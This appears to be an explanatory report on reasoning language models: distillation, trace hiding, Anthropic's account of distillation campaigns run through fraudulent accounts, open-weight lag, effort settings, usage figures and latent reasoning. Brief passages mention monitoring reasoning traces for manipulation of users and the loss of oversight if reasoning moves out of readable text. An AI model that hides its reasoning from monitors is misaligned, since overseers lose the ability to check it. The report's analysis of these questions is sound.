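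The entries for Moonshot and Meta are less certain because they don't come from the companies' own announcements. Meta's date comes from Epoch AI's model data. *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (Willison, 2025), published the day that model came out, lists Mistral and Meta's Llama as the only big model families without an official reasoning model.

The table lists the first version of each model that the public could try, and several were unfinished. xAI was still training Grok 3 when it became available, and DeepSeek released the full R1 two months after its preview.

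### What developers could learn in public

OpenAI did not disclose o1's training algorithm, the problems used in training, or the model's size. But competitors could learn from the launch article that large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought worked, and that accuracy kept rising with more of this training. Even without the details, knowing that an approach works is very useful to a company deciding where to spend its research budget. OpenAI also printed several of o1-preview's reasoning traces as examples.

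Some developers were probably already close to the method. DeepSeek had described GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, in a paper on mathematical reasoning in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had reportedly worked on reasoning models since 2023. Reinforcement learning, written-out steps and mathematics problems with known answers were all familiar, so more than one company had probably thought of combining them.

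DeepSeek's preview came 69 days after o1-preview, but that gap doesn't show how much DeepSeek worked out independently. R1-Zero's main training run later took only about eight days, so a team that already had the tools could have reacted to OpenAI's launch within the 69 days. Alibaba's QwQ looks more like imitation, and Willison called it "clearly inspired" by o1.

DeepSeek's technical report of January 2025 removed much of the guesswork for other developers by describing the algorithm, the rewards and the stages of training. It showed that a simple check of the final answer was enough of a reward. It also described DeepSeek's failed attempts to use process reward models and tree search, which can save a competitor months of work on them. DeepSeek published settings such as the learning rate and the batch size only in September, in the *Nature* version. Later improvements also spread through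 published papers. When Khatri and colleagues, most of them at Meta, looked for the best way to scale this training, they chose a clipping rule from a paper by the Chinese company MiniMax.

A developer that downloads a base model with open weights doesn't have to pay for pre-training, which usually costs more than the reasoning training that follows. Nvidia built Llama-Nemotron Ultra from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. According to Epoch AI, pre-training the Llama model took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, hundreds of times as much as Nvidia's own reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's licence for R1 also lets anyone use the model commercially and train new models on its output, according to the newsletter article *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*.

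DeepSeek didn't release its training code or data with R1. Within days, the AI company Hugging Face started a project called Open R1 to recreate them in public. Free software such as verl, from TikTok's owner ByteDance, handles a difficult part of the training, in which the same chips must alternate between generating thousands of answers and updating the model. Other groups published collections of problems with checked answers. These projects probably mattered most to universities and small companies, since the largest developers have their own tools.

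### Distillation, step by step

A developer can also skip most of the reinforcement learning by training its model on the reasoning traces of a model that has already been through it. The model that supplies the traces is called the teacher, and the one trained on them is called the student.

1. The developer sends the teacher many problems and saves each trace along with its answer. Several attempts per problem help. If the teacher is right 60% of the time, four attempts produce at least one correct answer for 97% of problems.
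2. Software checks the answers and discards the wrong ones. It may also remove traces that are repetitive or mix languages. A correct answer can still follow from faulty reasoning, and this check won't catch that.
3. The student learns to reproduce the remaining traces one token at a time, just as in pre-training.
4. The developer can then run reinforcement learning on the student, which now starts from a much better position.

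In the third step, training lowers this quantity for each trace:

L(θ) = − Σₖ log π_θ(tₖ | q, t₁, …, tₖ₋₁)

Here q is the problem, tₖ is the k-th token of the teacher's text, and π_θ is the probability the student assigns to that token given the problem and the tokens before it. Suppose the teacher wrote "wait" where the student gave that word a probability of 1%. The word adds 4.6 to the sum. If training raises the probability to 50%, the word adds only 0.7.

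The student gets this correction at every token, rather than once per trace as in reinforcement learning. It can also learn from the teacher's solution to a problem it never solves on its own.

Distillation is therefore very cheap. DeepSeek used the 800,000 examples it had prepared for R1 to train six smaller models. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and a student with 32 billion parameters read them twice, training would take

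6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (800,000 × 5,000 × 2) ≈ 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP,

about a hundredth of what the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero and R1 took. But somebody has to train the teacher first.

### How good the copies are

DeepSeek published scores for its distilled models in the January report. These are the results for five of them, in percent, next to R1 and a model of the same size as one of the students that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone:

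| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| Distilled, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Distilled, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Distilled, 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Distilled, 70 billion | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 |
| Reinforcement learning only, 32 billion | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |

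A 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs scored almost 26 points higher on the AIME than a model of the same size trained with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek concluded that this method, called distillation, is the better choice for small models, but that surpassing the teacher model would probably still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

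The student models were much better at mathematics than at science. The 7-billion-parameter student beat o1-preview on the AIME, where o1-preview scored 44.6%, but trailed it by 24 points on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. A likely reason is that science questions require facts, and a model learns few facts by learning to write longer reasoning traces.

A model can pick up the method from a small set of examples. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues collected reasoning traces from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking on 1,000 questions and trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on them. The Qwen model's AIME score rose from 26.7% (8 problems) to 50.0% (15 problems). A thousand solutions are too few to teach competition mathematics from scratch, so the model presumably had most of the necessary skill already and learned when to use it. This fits Yue and colleagues' finding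 that base models can already solve many problems if they get enough attempts.

Larger companies have combined copying with reinforcement learning. Nvidia trained Llama-Nemotron on R1's traces before applying reinforcement learning, and the largest version scored about as well as R1 and o1 on benchmarks. Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning on traces from o3-mini, then ran a very short round of reinforcement learning. Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI and may have had better access to o3-mini's traces than ordinary customers. Epoch AI considers both models' benchmark results impressive.

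These results all come from mathematics, science and programming benchmarks, often with problems much like those in the training set, so they are weak evidence of performance on unfamiliar work. When a student is trained only on a teacher's successful traces, its training data contains few of the mistakes it will make, so it gets little practice in recovering from them. Reinforcement learning afterwards should help, because the student learns from its own attempts.

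### Why companies hide traces

A competitor needs a complete reasoning trace for the first step of distillation. OpenAI named "competitive advantage" as one reason for showing users only a summary of o1's trace, and Willison took this to mean that OpenAI wanted to stop other companies from training on its work.

OpenAI's other main reason for hiding the trace was safety. It wanted to read the trace for signs of trouble, such as a model trying to manipulate the user. That works only if the model can write freely, so OpenAI didn't want to train it to follow content policies in the trace. But an unfiltered trace may contain things that OpenAI doesn't want to show the public. To make up for hiding it, OpenAI trained the model to repeat any useful ideas from the trace in its answer. Willison was unhappy with the decision because he builds software on these models and wants to see how they handle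 his prompts.

Several companies that were catching up showed users the reasoning trace instead. DeepSeek's preview displayed it as the model wrote it, Google advertised in its changelog that users could see the model's "thought process", and xAI called Grok 3's mind "completely open". A company that is behind has less to lose from being copied, and a visible trace helps it attract users.

Hiding the trace doesn't fully prevent copying. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and says the companies went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at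 once.

According to Anthropic, DeepSeek's prompts gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to imagine and write out the reasoning behind it. This reasoning may not resemble what Claude originally did, but a student model can still learn from it if the steps lead to the right answer. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against rubrics, so Claude served as a reward model for DeepSeek's own reinforcement learning. Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

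Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other firms, so its evidence of large-scale copying seems fairly strong. Its claim that these companies' progress depends "in significant part" on American models is much harder to assess, because Anthropic competes with the companies, supports limits on chip exports to China, and gave no measurement of how much the copied data improved any model.

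The number of exchanges isn't conclusive either. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges equal less than a fifth of the number of examples it used for R1 in 2025. MiniMax's 13 million would be a very large training set by that standard.

Claude's traces also can't explain how the method first spread, because DeepSeek had a reasoning model three months before Anthropic did. OpenAI told the *Financial Times* in January 2025 that it had seen evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. DeepSeek later told the reviewers of its *Nature* paper that R1 hadn't learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that its pre-training web text would have included some AI output.

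Companies routinely distill their own large models into cheaper ones, and Fortune (2026) asked where illicit copying ends and standard practice begins. In these cases the difference is mainly whether the developer gave permission. DeepSeek's licence allows training on R1's traces, while Anthropic says the collection of Claude's answers broke its terms of service.

Anthropic now looks for prompts meant to extract Claude's reasoning, shares warning signs with other companies and is working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training other models. This last measure is difficult because clear explanations that help customers are also useful as training data.

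### How long open-weight models take to catch up

ECI scores give a rough measure of the lag. The table uses Epoch AI's data from September 2026 and shows, for each closed model, the first open-weight model to reach the same score. The last column instead starts from the open-weight model and counts back to the first closed model that scored at least as high.

| Closed model | First open-weight match | Months until matched | Months behind an equal closed model |
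|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview: 135.8 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025: 139.7 | 4.3 | 1.1 (o1) |
| o1: 142.7 | Qwen3-235B Thinking, July 2025: 144.8 | 7.2 | 3.3 (o3) |
| o3: 147.1 | Kimi K2.5, January 2026: 148.2 | 9.4 | 5.7 (GPT-5) |
| GPT-5: 150.0 | GLM-5.1, April 2026: 150.9 | 8.0 | 4.6 (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| Gemini 3 Pro: 153.1 | Kimi K3, July 2026: 157.3 | 7.9 | 4.4 (GPT-5.4 Pro) |

The average is 7.4 months on the first measure and 3.8 on the second. The first is the better guide to how long a new ability will stay behind a company's paywall. The second shows how far back one would have to go to find a closed model as good as a new open-weight release.

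Epoch AI's data labels the Qwen3 model and Kimi K2.5 as open-weight, but gives no label for GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Excluding GLM-5.1 makes little difference, because Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which is labeled open-weight, passed GPT-5 less than two weeks later. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) describes Kimi K3 as by far the largest open-weight model, with 2.8 trillion parameters. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max passed Gemini 3 Pro two months before Kimi K3 did, but Alibaba probably offered it only through its own service, as it did with the earlier Qwen3-Max.

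These lags are rough. Scores have recently risen by 14 points a year, so a two-point error in a score changes a lag by almost two months. DeepSeek-V3.2 came within 0.6 points of o3 in December 2025, so the lag behind o3 could also be put at seven and a half months. By September 2026, when the data ends, no open-weight model had matched GPT-5.4 Pro, released that March.

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the lag had averaged four months since January, close to the second measure. The average gap was 8 points, though, which would take nearly seven months to close at 14 points a year. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and 7 points, and Bogaart and colleagues said the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

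Other estimates vary by skill. The UK's AI Security Institute found that open-weight models lagged the frontier by four to seven months in cybersecurity, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). By October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cybersecurity lag at six to seven months, and the lag on a test of interpreting photographs of half-built IKEA furniture at about seven.

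A gap on one index can also nearly disappear on another. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis and found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months. On the ECI, GLM-5.2 was still 4.5 points behind.

### What the scores miss

The lag seems to be much longer on tests that developers can't see in advance. *How far behind are open models*, a forum post from 2026, examined 17 benchmarks. For each one, it set a series of score thresholds and measured how long after the first closed model an open-weight model crossed each threshold. Open-weight models were four to six months behind on the nine benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months behind on the eight with private ones. On both kinds, the gap was smallest around the release of R1 and had grown since.

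The simplest explanation is that developers of open-weight models let public questions into their training data or tuned the models for familiar tests. The post speculates that the lag on real work may be even longer, because big closed developers have more varied data and more feedback from paying customers.

The private tests may also exaggerate the gap. To keep questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a faulty setup there can lower the score. Closed models are tested more often, which gives them more chances at a lucky early result. Some of the private tests aren't fully private, and the exposure has mostly favored closed models. OpenAI, for example, had access to FrontierMath questions.

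A reader commenting on the post gives two examples. METR measured a time horizon of 58 minutes for a Kimi K2 model from November 2025, about the same as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was more than eight months older. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of unfamiliar visual puzzles, DeepSeek-V4 Pro scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79% in a US government test, although the two models came out a day apart.

Developers' own comparisons can be far more favorable to their models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published for it, according to scaling01, but it is almost four points behind GPT-5.6 Sol on the ECI.

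None of this shows how much of the weakness comes from distillation, since these companies also do their own reinforcement learning and usually have less compute. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵, about eleven times as much, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 on the ECI. Better methods, copied traces and training aimed at benchmarks could each explain how it came that close with much less compute.

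### Reasoning on a personal computer

Whether a model fits on a personal computer depends mostly on memory. The file size in gigabytes is roughly the number of parameters in billions times the bits used to store each one, divided by eight. R1 needs about 671 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter, far more than an ordinary computer has. A model with 32 billion parameters needs 32 gigabytes at 8 bits and 16 at 4 bits, though storing the parameters less precisely can make the model slightly worse.

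Small reasoning models appeared almost at once. In November 2024, people could already download QwQ-32B-Preview as a 20-gigabyte file. Willison (2025), in *QwQ-32B*, reported that its successor came in March 2025 in versions of about 17 to 35 gigabytes, and that Alibaba's Qwen team said it performed comparably to R1. Three months later, Willison (2025), in *Magistral*, ran the smaller of Mistral's two models on his own machine from a 25-gigabyte file. Mistral warned that its quality might decline after 40,000 tokens of text, which is a limitation for a model that writes long traces.

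Small models have since passed the first large reasoning models on the ECI. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model with about 20 billion parameters, scored 136.8 in August 2025, a point above o1-preview from eleven months earlier. That difference is well within the margin of error. The evidence is stronger for Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, released in April 2026, which scored 145.0, compared with 142.7 for o1, which came out sixteen months earlier.

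The "A3B" in that name means the model uses only about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token. This makes it much faster on a home computer, where the speed of reading parameters from memory limits how fast a model can write. Suppose a laptop can read 400 gigabytes per second. If a 20-gigabyte model uses all its parameters for each token, the laptop can write at most 20 tokens per second, and a trace of 10,000 tokens takes more than eight minutes. If the model reads only 2 gigabytes per token, the limit is 200 tokens per second and the same trace takes less than a minute.

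Small models lack knowledge most of all. The smallest model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 solved three times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o, but scored 33.8% on GPQA Diamond, where GPT-4o scored 50.6% and guessing gives 25%. xAI recommended Grok 3 mini for technical problems that don't require much knowledge of the world. With reasoning off, Grok 3 mini answered 21.7% of the factual questions in the SimpleQA test, about half as many as the full Grok 3. A search tool can supply some missing facts, but the model still needs enough knowledge to choose what to search for.

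For some work, a model that is a year behind is good enough. One programmer who commented on *How far behind are open models* had access to Claude Opus 4.6 but sometimes chose a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters. It automated the boring parts, and he had to supervise it closely, so he still understood his own code.

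## How reasoning became a setting inside ordinary models

The first reasoning models were separate products, and users had to decide which questions to use them for. By late 2026, customers could no longer switch reasoning off in the most capable models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and mainly chose how much reasoning the models did.

### One model with a switch

In early 2025, a ChatGPT subscriber who wanted help with an email would pick GPT-4o, and one with a hard mathematics problem would pick o1. Subscribers had to know which model suited which task, and OpenAI had to train and run both. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic presented that February as the first hybrid model, could either answer at once or write a reasoning trace first. Programmers who called it from their own software through Anthropic's API could also set a thinking budget, the maximum number of tokens for the trace. Alibaba's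 Qwen3, released in April with downloadable weights, offered a similar choice between answering at once and reasoning first.

Alibaba dropped the switch three months later. Its Qwen team said it would train Thinking and Instruct versions separately to get the best quality from each. The largest hybrid Qwen3, released in April, has an ECI score of 139.6 in Epoch AI's data. July's Thinking version scores about five points higher, and the Instruct version slightly lower. That fits the team's explanation, but the July models also had three more months of development, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training them separately. DeepSeek did the opposite in August, combining the functions of V3 and R1 in a single model, DeepSeek-V3.1.

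### The router and its reversals

OpenAI tried to remove the choice between fast and reasoning models with GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o and several reasoning models as ChatGPT's default in August 2025. A router sent each message to one kind of model or the other, depending on how hard the request seemed, whether it needed tools and whether the user had asked for careful thought. 9to5Mac calls this automatic routing GPT-5's defining feature.

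The router broke down for part of the launch, which made GPT-5 look worse than it was. Within a week, OpenAI added a menu with automatic, fast and thinking options, and let paying subscribers go back to GPT-4o. In December, according to *Wired*, it took free users and those on its cheapest plan off the router. They then got the fast model, GPT-5.2 Instant, unless they chose reasoning.

A router has to decide before any work has started, and a question's wording is a poor guide to its difficulty. "Is 1,000,001 a prime number?" is a short question, but answering it takes a search for factors (it is 101 × 9,901). A model that controls its own thinking can start on the question and keep going if it turns out to be harder than it looked.

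OpenAI's default for programmers also moved back and forth. According to Microsoft's developer documentation page *ReasoningEffort type*, OpenAI's reasoning models before GPT-5.1 used medium effort by default and did not let programmers turn reasoning off. GPT-5.1, from November 2025, did no reasoning unless the programmer asked for it. By GPT-5.5, in April 2026, the default was medium again, according to OpenAI's developer guide.

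### From token budgets to effort

A thinking budget requires the customer to guess how many tokens a problem needs. Anthropic began to replace budgets in November 2025, when it gave Claude Opus 4.5 an effort setting. Anthropic said at the time that effort affects everything the model writes, including answers and tool calls, so the setting works even with thinking off.

Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* advises users of the coding agent to raise the effort level if Claude failed because it skipped a file or didn't run the tests. It recommends a more capable model if Claude had all the relevant information and clearly tried, but still got the answer wrong.

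Anthropic's *Extended thinking* describes the fixed budget as deprecated but still working on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Newer Claude models reject requests that contain one and use adaptive thinking instead, which means the model decides on each request whether to write a trace. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, a simple factual question may get a direct reply, while a tricky bug leads to a longer trace. The effort level is only "soft guidance" for this decision. Anthropic says Claude almost always thinks at the default level, high. At the low level it skips thinking on simple tasks, and at the maximum it always thinks.

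OpenAI's levels run from "none" through "low", "medium" and "high" to "max", and within each level its models also reason longer on harder tasks. A trace can take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. OpenAI advises programmers who are starting out to leave room for at least 25,000 tokens of reasoning and output. If a request hits its token limit during the reasoning, the customer pays for the tokens and may get no answer. At GPT-6.2 Astra's price of $40 per million output tokens, 25,000 tokens cost $1.

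Reasoning levels don't correspond to fixed amounts of reasoning. Vaibhav Srivastav of OpenAI advised people moving from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol to start one level lower than the one they had been using, according to The Decoder.

The steps between levels are uneven too. In *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, Willison (2026) compared models' drawings of a pelican riding a bicycle. GPT-6.2 Astra's drawing cost 11.55 cents at high effort, 17.70 cents at the next level and 88.71 cents at the maximum. At $40 per million tokens, that is about 2,900, 4,400 and 22,200 tokens. The older GPT-6 Astra, at $50 per million, had used about 3,700, 6,800 and 12,600 tokens at the same three levels. These numbers are rough because they come from one drawing per setting, but the same label clearly produced different amounts of thinking in two models from the same company.

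Extra effort usually helps. According to *Finding the Performance–Cost–Speed Sweet Spot With LLMs*, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 51 points on one index at low effort and 61 at maximum effort, which costs about five times as much.

### How one model learns several levels

A label such as "low" has no effect on a reasoning trace until training connects the two. Developers can do this with examples to imitate, rewards, or both.

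Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how the company trained the hybrid version to switch reasoning on and off. The team first taught the base model to write long reasoning traces from worked examples, then ran reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems with checkable answers. Over 170 steps of reinforcement learning, the largest model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 70.1% to 85.1%. After these two stages, the model still had not learned when to answer without a trace.

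The next stage trained the model on a mixture of answers with reasoning traces and direct answers without them. The model had written the solutions with traces, so these examples preserved what it could already do. The direct answers covered ordinary requests, such as creative writing, as well as mathematics and programming. A short command in the user's message specified which kind of answer to give. Direct answers had an empty space where the trace would have been, so software can force a direct answer by supplying that empty space itself. Some examples with traces had no command, which made reasoning the default.

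A last round of reinforcement learning covered more than 20 kinds of task. In conversations where the command kept changing, a 32-billion-parameter version's score for obeying it rose from 88.7 to 98.9 during this round. But the same version's AIME score with thinking on fell from 83.8% to 81.4% over the last two stages. The team accepted that loss to make the model more versatile, and similar losses may have contributed to the team's decision to split the versions in July.

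Qwen3's training did not cover budgets between no reasoning and full reasoning. When a reasoning trace reached the user's limit, software cut it off and inserted a sentence stating that time was short and the model had to answer now. The model then answered from the unfinished trace, and its accuracy rose smoothly as the limit increased. The drawback is that the model did not adjust its trace to fit the limit.

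Reinforcement learning can teach a model to plan for a given length. In *L1* (2025), Aggarwal and Welleck put a target number of tokens into each prompt and gave each answer this reward:

r = c − 0.0003 × |n_target − n|

Here c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and n is the number of tokens the model wrote. With a target of 1,000 tokens, a correct answer of 1,500 tokens earns 0.85 and one of 3,000 tokens earns 0.4. A wrong answer of exactly 1,000 tokens earns 0, so correctness matters more than length unless the model misses the target by over 3,333 tokens.

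Moonshot's Kimi k1.5 had no target. Its training compared the lengths of several answers to the same problem and adjusted the reward of each by

λ = 0.5 − (length − shortest)/(longest − shortest).

Correct answers of 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens get length rewards of +0.5, 0 and −0.5, respectively. A wrong answer can receive the penalty for length but never the bonus for brevity, because otherwise the model could earn rewards by giving up quickly. Moonshot introduced the length reward gradually because it could slow learning early in training.

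A developer could create several effort levels by training with a different penalty per token under each label. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 point, that the penalty per 1,000 tokens is 0.05 points at low effort and 0.005 at high effort, and that checking an answer takes 2,000 tokens. If the check raises the chance of being right from 80% to 85%, it gains 0.05 points on average. The penalty for the check is 0.10 points at low effort and 0.01 at high effort, so training would favor it only at high effort. On a harder question, where the same check raises the chance from 40% to 60%, it gains 0.20 points, so training would favor it at both levels. A model trained this way would think longer about hard questions without anyone labeling them as hard.

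OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, let users set the reasoning level to low, medium or high with a line in the instructions at the start of the conversation. The average reasoning trace gets longer at each higher level. OpenAI described the levels but did not disclose the reward it used to train them.

### Which models can still switch it off

Anthropic and OpenAI have been removing the option to turn reasoning off from their top models. In August 2026, Willison (2026) listed Claude Fable 5 as always thinking, while programmers could still turn thinking off in Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. They can't in the newer Opus 5.5. OpenAI's July flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, also had an off setting (OpenAI, *GPT-5.6 Sol*), but GPT-6 Astra and its successor do not.

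This table combines the two companies' documentation for programmers, including OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* and Anthropic's list of thinking settings.

| Model | Default | Can a programmer switch reasoning off? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | Reasoning on | No |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Medium effort | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | Medium effort | Yes |
| GPT-6 Luna | Medium effort | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Adaptive, high effort | No |
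| Claude Opus 5.5 | Adaptive | No |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Adaptive | In part, at high effort or below |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Adaptive | Yes, at high effort or below |

With the partial setting, Sonnet 5.5 skips thinking before it starts work. It still thinks at the lowest level between tool calls, according to the documentation for Kiro, a coding tool. This suits an agent that should start quickly but needs to interpret tool results.

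Anthropic describes adaptive thinking as "always on" in Fable 5.2, but the model still determines when to think and how much, so an answer may come without a reasoning trace. Customers can't turn thinking off, and at most effort levels they can't ensure that the model thinks before a given answer.

Google removed the option to turn reasoning off in one of its models before OpenAI and Anthropic did. Its 2025 documentation listed a minimum thinking budget of 128 tokens for Gemini 2.5 Pro, though users of the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash could set the budget to zero. Effort settings have also spread widely. The nine models that Kryukov and colleagues tested at default and maximum effort came from six companies, including Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek.

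The default effort and the option to turn thinking off can also vary by product. OpenAI's API runs GPT-5.6 at medium effort by default, while Kiro runs it at high effort. When Claude Opus 5 was new, programmers could turn off its thinking at high effort or below, but Claude app users could not, according to Anthropic's help pages.

Most people who use ChatGPT don't use OpenAI's newest models. According to Digital Matters' *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November 2026 for ChatGPT Work and Codex, its products for longer tasks and for programming, while the regular Chat tab kept its existing models. OpenAI's launch post and release notes didn't list a free plan among those with access, and company and university workspaces got the models only after an administrator enabled them. OpenAI can therefore offer a flagship model that always reasons while its chat service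 often answers without reasoning.

### The fast models that remain

Companies keep fast models because generating a reasoning trace takes too long for some uses. OpenAI recommends its "none" reasoning setting for voice, quick information retrieval and classification. In a spoken conversation, 500 tokens of hidden reasoning at 100 tokens per second would add five seconds of silence before each reply.

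Reducing reasoning lowers capability substantially. GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May 2026, has an ECI score of 143.6 in Epoch AI's data, against 158.7 for GPT-5.5, released twelve days earlier. At 14 points a year, that gap equals about 13 months of progress. Even GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest model in an older OpenAI family, scored higher than Instant, at 146.3. It is unclear from the names whether Instant and GPT-5.5 share a base model, so some of the difference could come from size rather than reasoning.

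If Epoch AI's slower trend line, for models without reasoning training, had continued to May 2026, it would have reached 143.1, almost the same as GPT-5.5 Instant's score. That is consistent with the idea that fast models have kept improving at the old pace while reasoning models have improved faster. But one model can't establish a trend, and Qwen3-Max had a similar score seven months earlier.

### How much people use it

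The largest public study of usage comes from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models. It covers metadata from more than 100 trillion tokens, according to OpenRouter's *The 2025 State of AI Report* (2025). In the full study, models built for reasoning went from a negligible share of tokens at the start of 2025 to more than half by the end of the year.

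That doesn't mean half of all requests used reasoning. If a request to a reasoning model takes k times as many tokens as any other request, and reasoning models handle a share r of requests, their share of tokens is

s = rk / (rk + 1 − r).

If reasoning models account for half of all tokens and their requests are k times as long as other requests, they receive 1/(1 + k) of requests. That is 20% when their requests are four times as long and about 9% when they are ten times as long. The study also sorted requests by model, so a request to a hybrid model could count as reasoning even when the customer had switched thinking off.

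OpenRouter's customers aren't typical either. They are mostly developers, who choose their models deliberately and use them heavily for programming. According to *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025), OpenRouter handled more than 1 trillion tokens a day in late 2025, while OpenAI's API averaged about 8.6 trillion a day that October, excluding ChatGPT.

Figures for ChatGPT were far lower. In August 2025, days after GPT-5 came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had gone from under 1% to 7%. For subscribers to the Plus plan, it had gone from 7% to 24%. If one user in twenty paid, the overall share would have been

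0.95 × 7% + 0.05 × 24% ≈ 8%.

Someone who used reasoning for one message in thirty still counts, so the share of messages was probably lower. Most free users had evidently never picked a reasoning model, so the jump shows how much the default matters. It also suggests that use fell again when OpenAI took free users off the router in December.

By 2026, sorting tokens by model had become much less informative. Almost every new frontier model can reason, so the share of tokens from reasoning-capable models approaches 100%, even if many requests produce no reasoning trace. Token counts have also become less reliable, because newer models can do the same work with fewer tokens. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI promises better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens.

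An outside test supports the claim about tokens. *OpenAI may be in cost control mode* (2026), by micjm, uses contests between models on real work and reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol reason much less than their opponents, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol were about average. micjm suspects that OpenAI tuned the new models to save money, and reports that their release was widely panned. Shorter traces alone don't show whether the models became more efficient or OpenAI cut back on thinking that would have helped. Willison's pelican comparison is consistent with a mixture of the two, since GPT-6.2 Astra used fewer tokens than its predecessor at the two lower settings he compared but far more at the maximum.

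### Will the written trace last?

A model that does more work in each forward pass could stop needing traces. Without a trace, GPT-5.5 correctly answers half of the questions that are three minutes long. If the pace that Ward and colleagues measured continues, the best models would do the same with 24-minute questions in 2029 and with questions of about an hour and a half in 2031. By then, much of what people ask a chatbot would need no trace.

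The hardest work would still need reasoning traces. The comparable length for software tasks with traces has been doubling twice as fast as the length without them, so the advantage of a trace on this measure has been doubling every year. Epoch AI adds that the improvement without traces doesn't seem to come from reinforcement learning and may depend on larger models, which cost more per token to run. A developer may find it cheaper to have a small model write 500 tokens of reasoning than to build a model large enough to do without them.

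Researchers have also tried to keep the long computation without having the model write it out as text. When a model writes a token, it compresses an internal state of thousands of numbers into a single choice from its vocabulary. With 100,000 possible tokens, that choice carries at most 17 bits. A state of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 65,536 bits, although a model could hardly use all of that.

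In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues fed a model's internal state directly back into it as its next input. They started with written reasoning steps and gradually replaced them with these internal ones. On a logic puzzle that requires searching through many connections, their small model, GPT-2, solved 97.0% of the problems with internal steps and 77.5% with written steps, and it needed less than a third as many steps when they were internal. But on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, it solved 34.1% with internal steps, compared with 42.9% with written steps and 16.5% with neither.

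Geiping and colleagues (2025) built a model that repeats some of its layers before producing each token, with the user choosing how many times. They pre-trained the 3.5-billion-parameter model on 800 billion tokens, and it did better on reasoning problems when it repeated those layers more times. This is a more serious test than one using GPT-2, but the model was still far smaller than a frontier model.

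Internal reasoning is harder to train than written reasoning. When a model learns from an existing text, the chips can process all the tokens in parallel because every token is already known, but internal states have to be calculated one after another. GRPO also needs several different attempts at each problem and the probability of each one. Written reasoning provides both because the software picks each token at random using the model's probabilities. Feeding an internal state back gives the same result every time unless the developer adds randomness.

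Safety is another reason to keep reasoning in text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that the largest Gemma 3 model can perform at most about 12,000 consecutive operations before it has to produce text a person could read. A model that fed its internal state back into itself a thousand times could perform more than 10 million without producing any. Korbak and colleagues (2025), a group with members from several leading AI companies, urged developers to consider how a new design would affect people's ability to monitor a model's reasoning.

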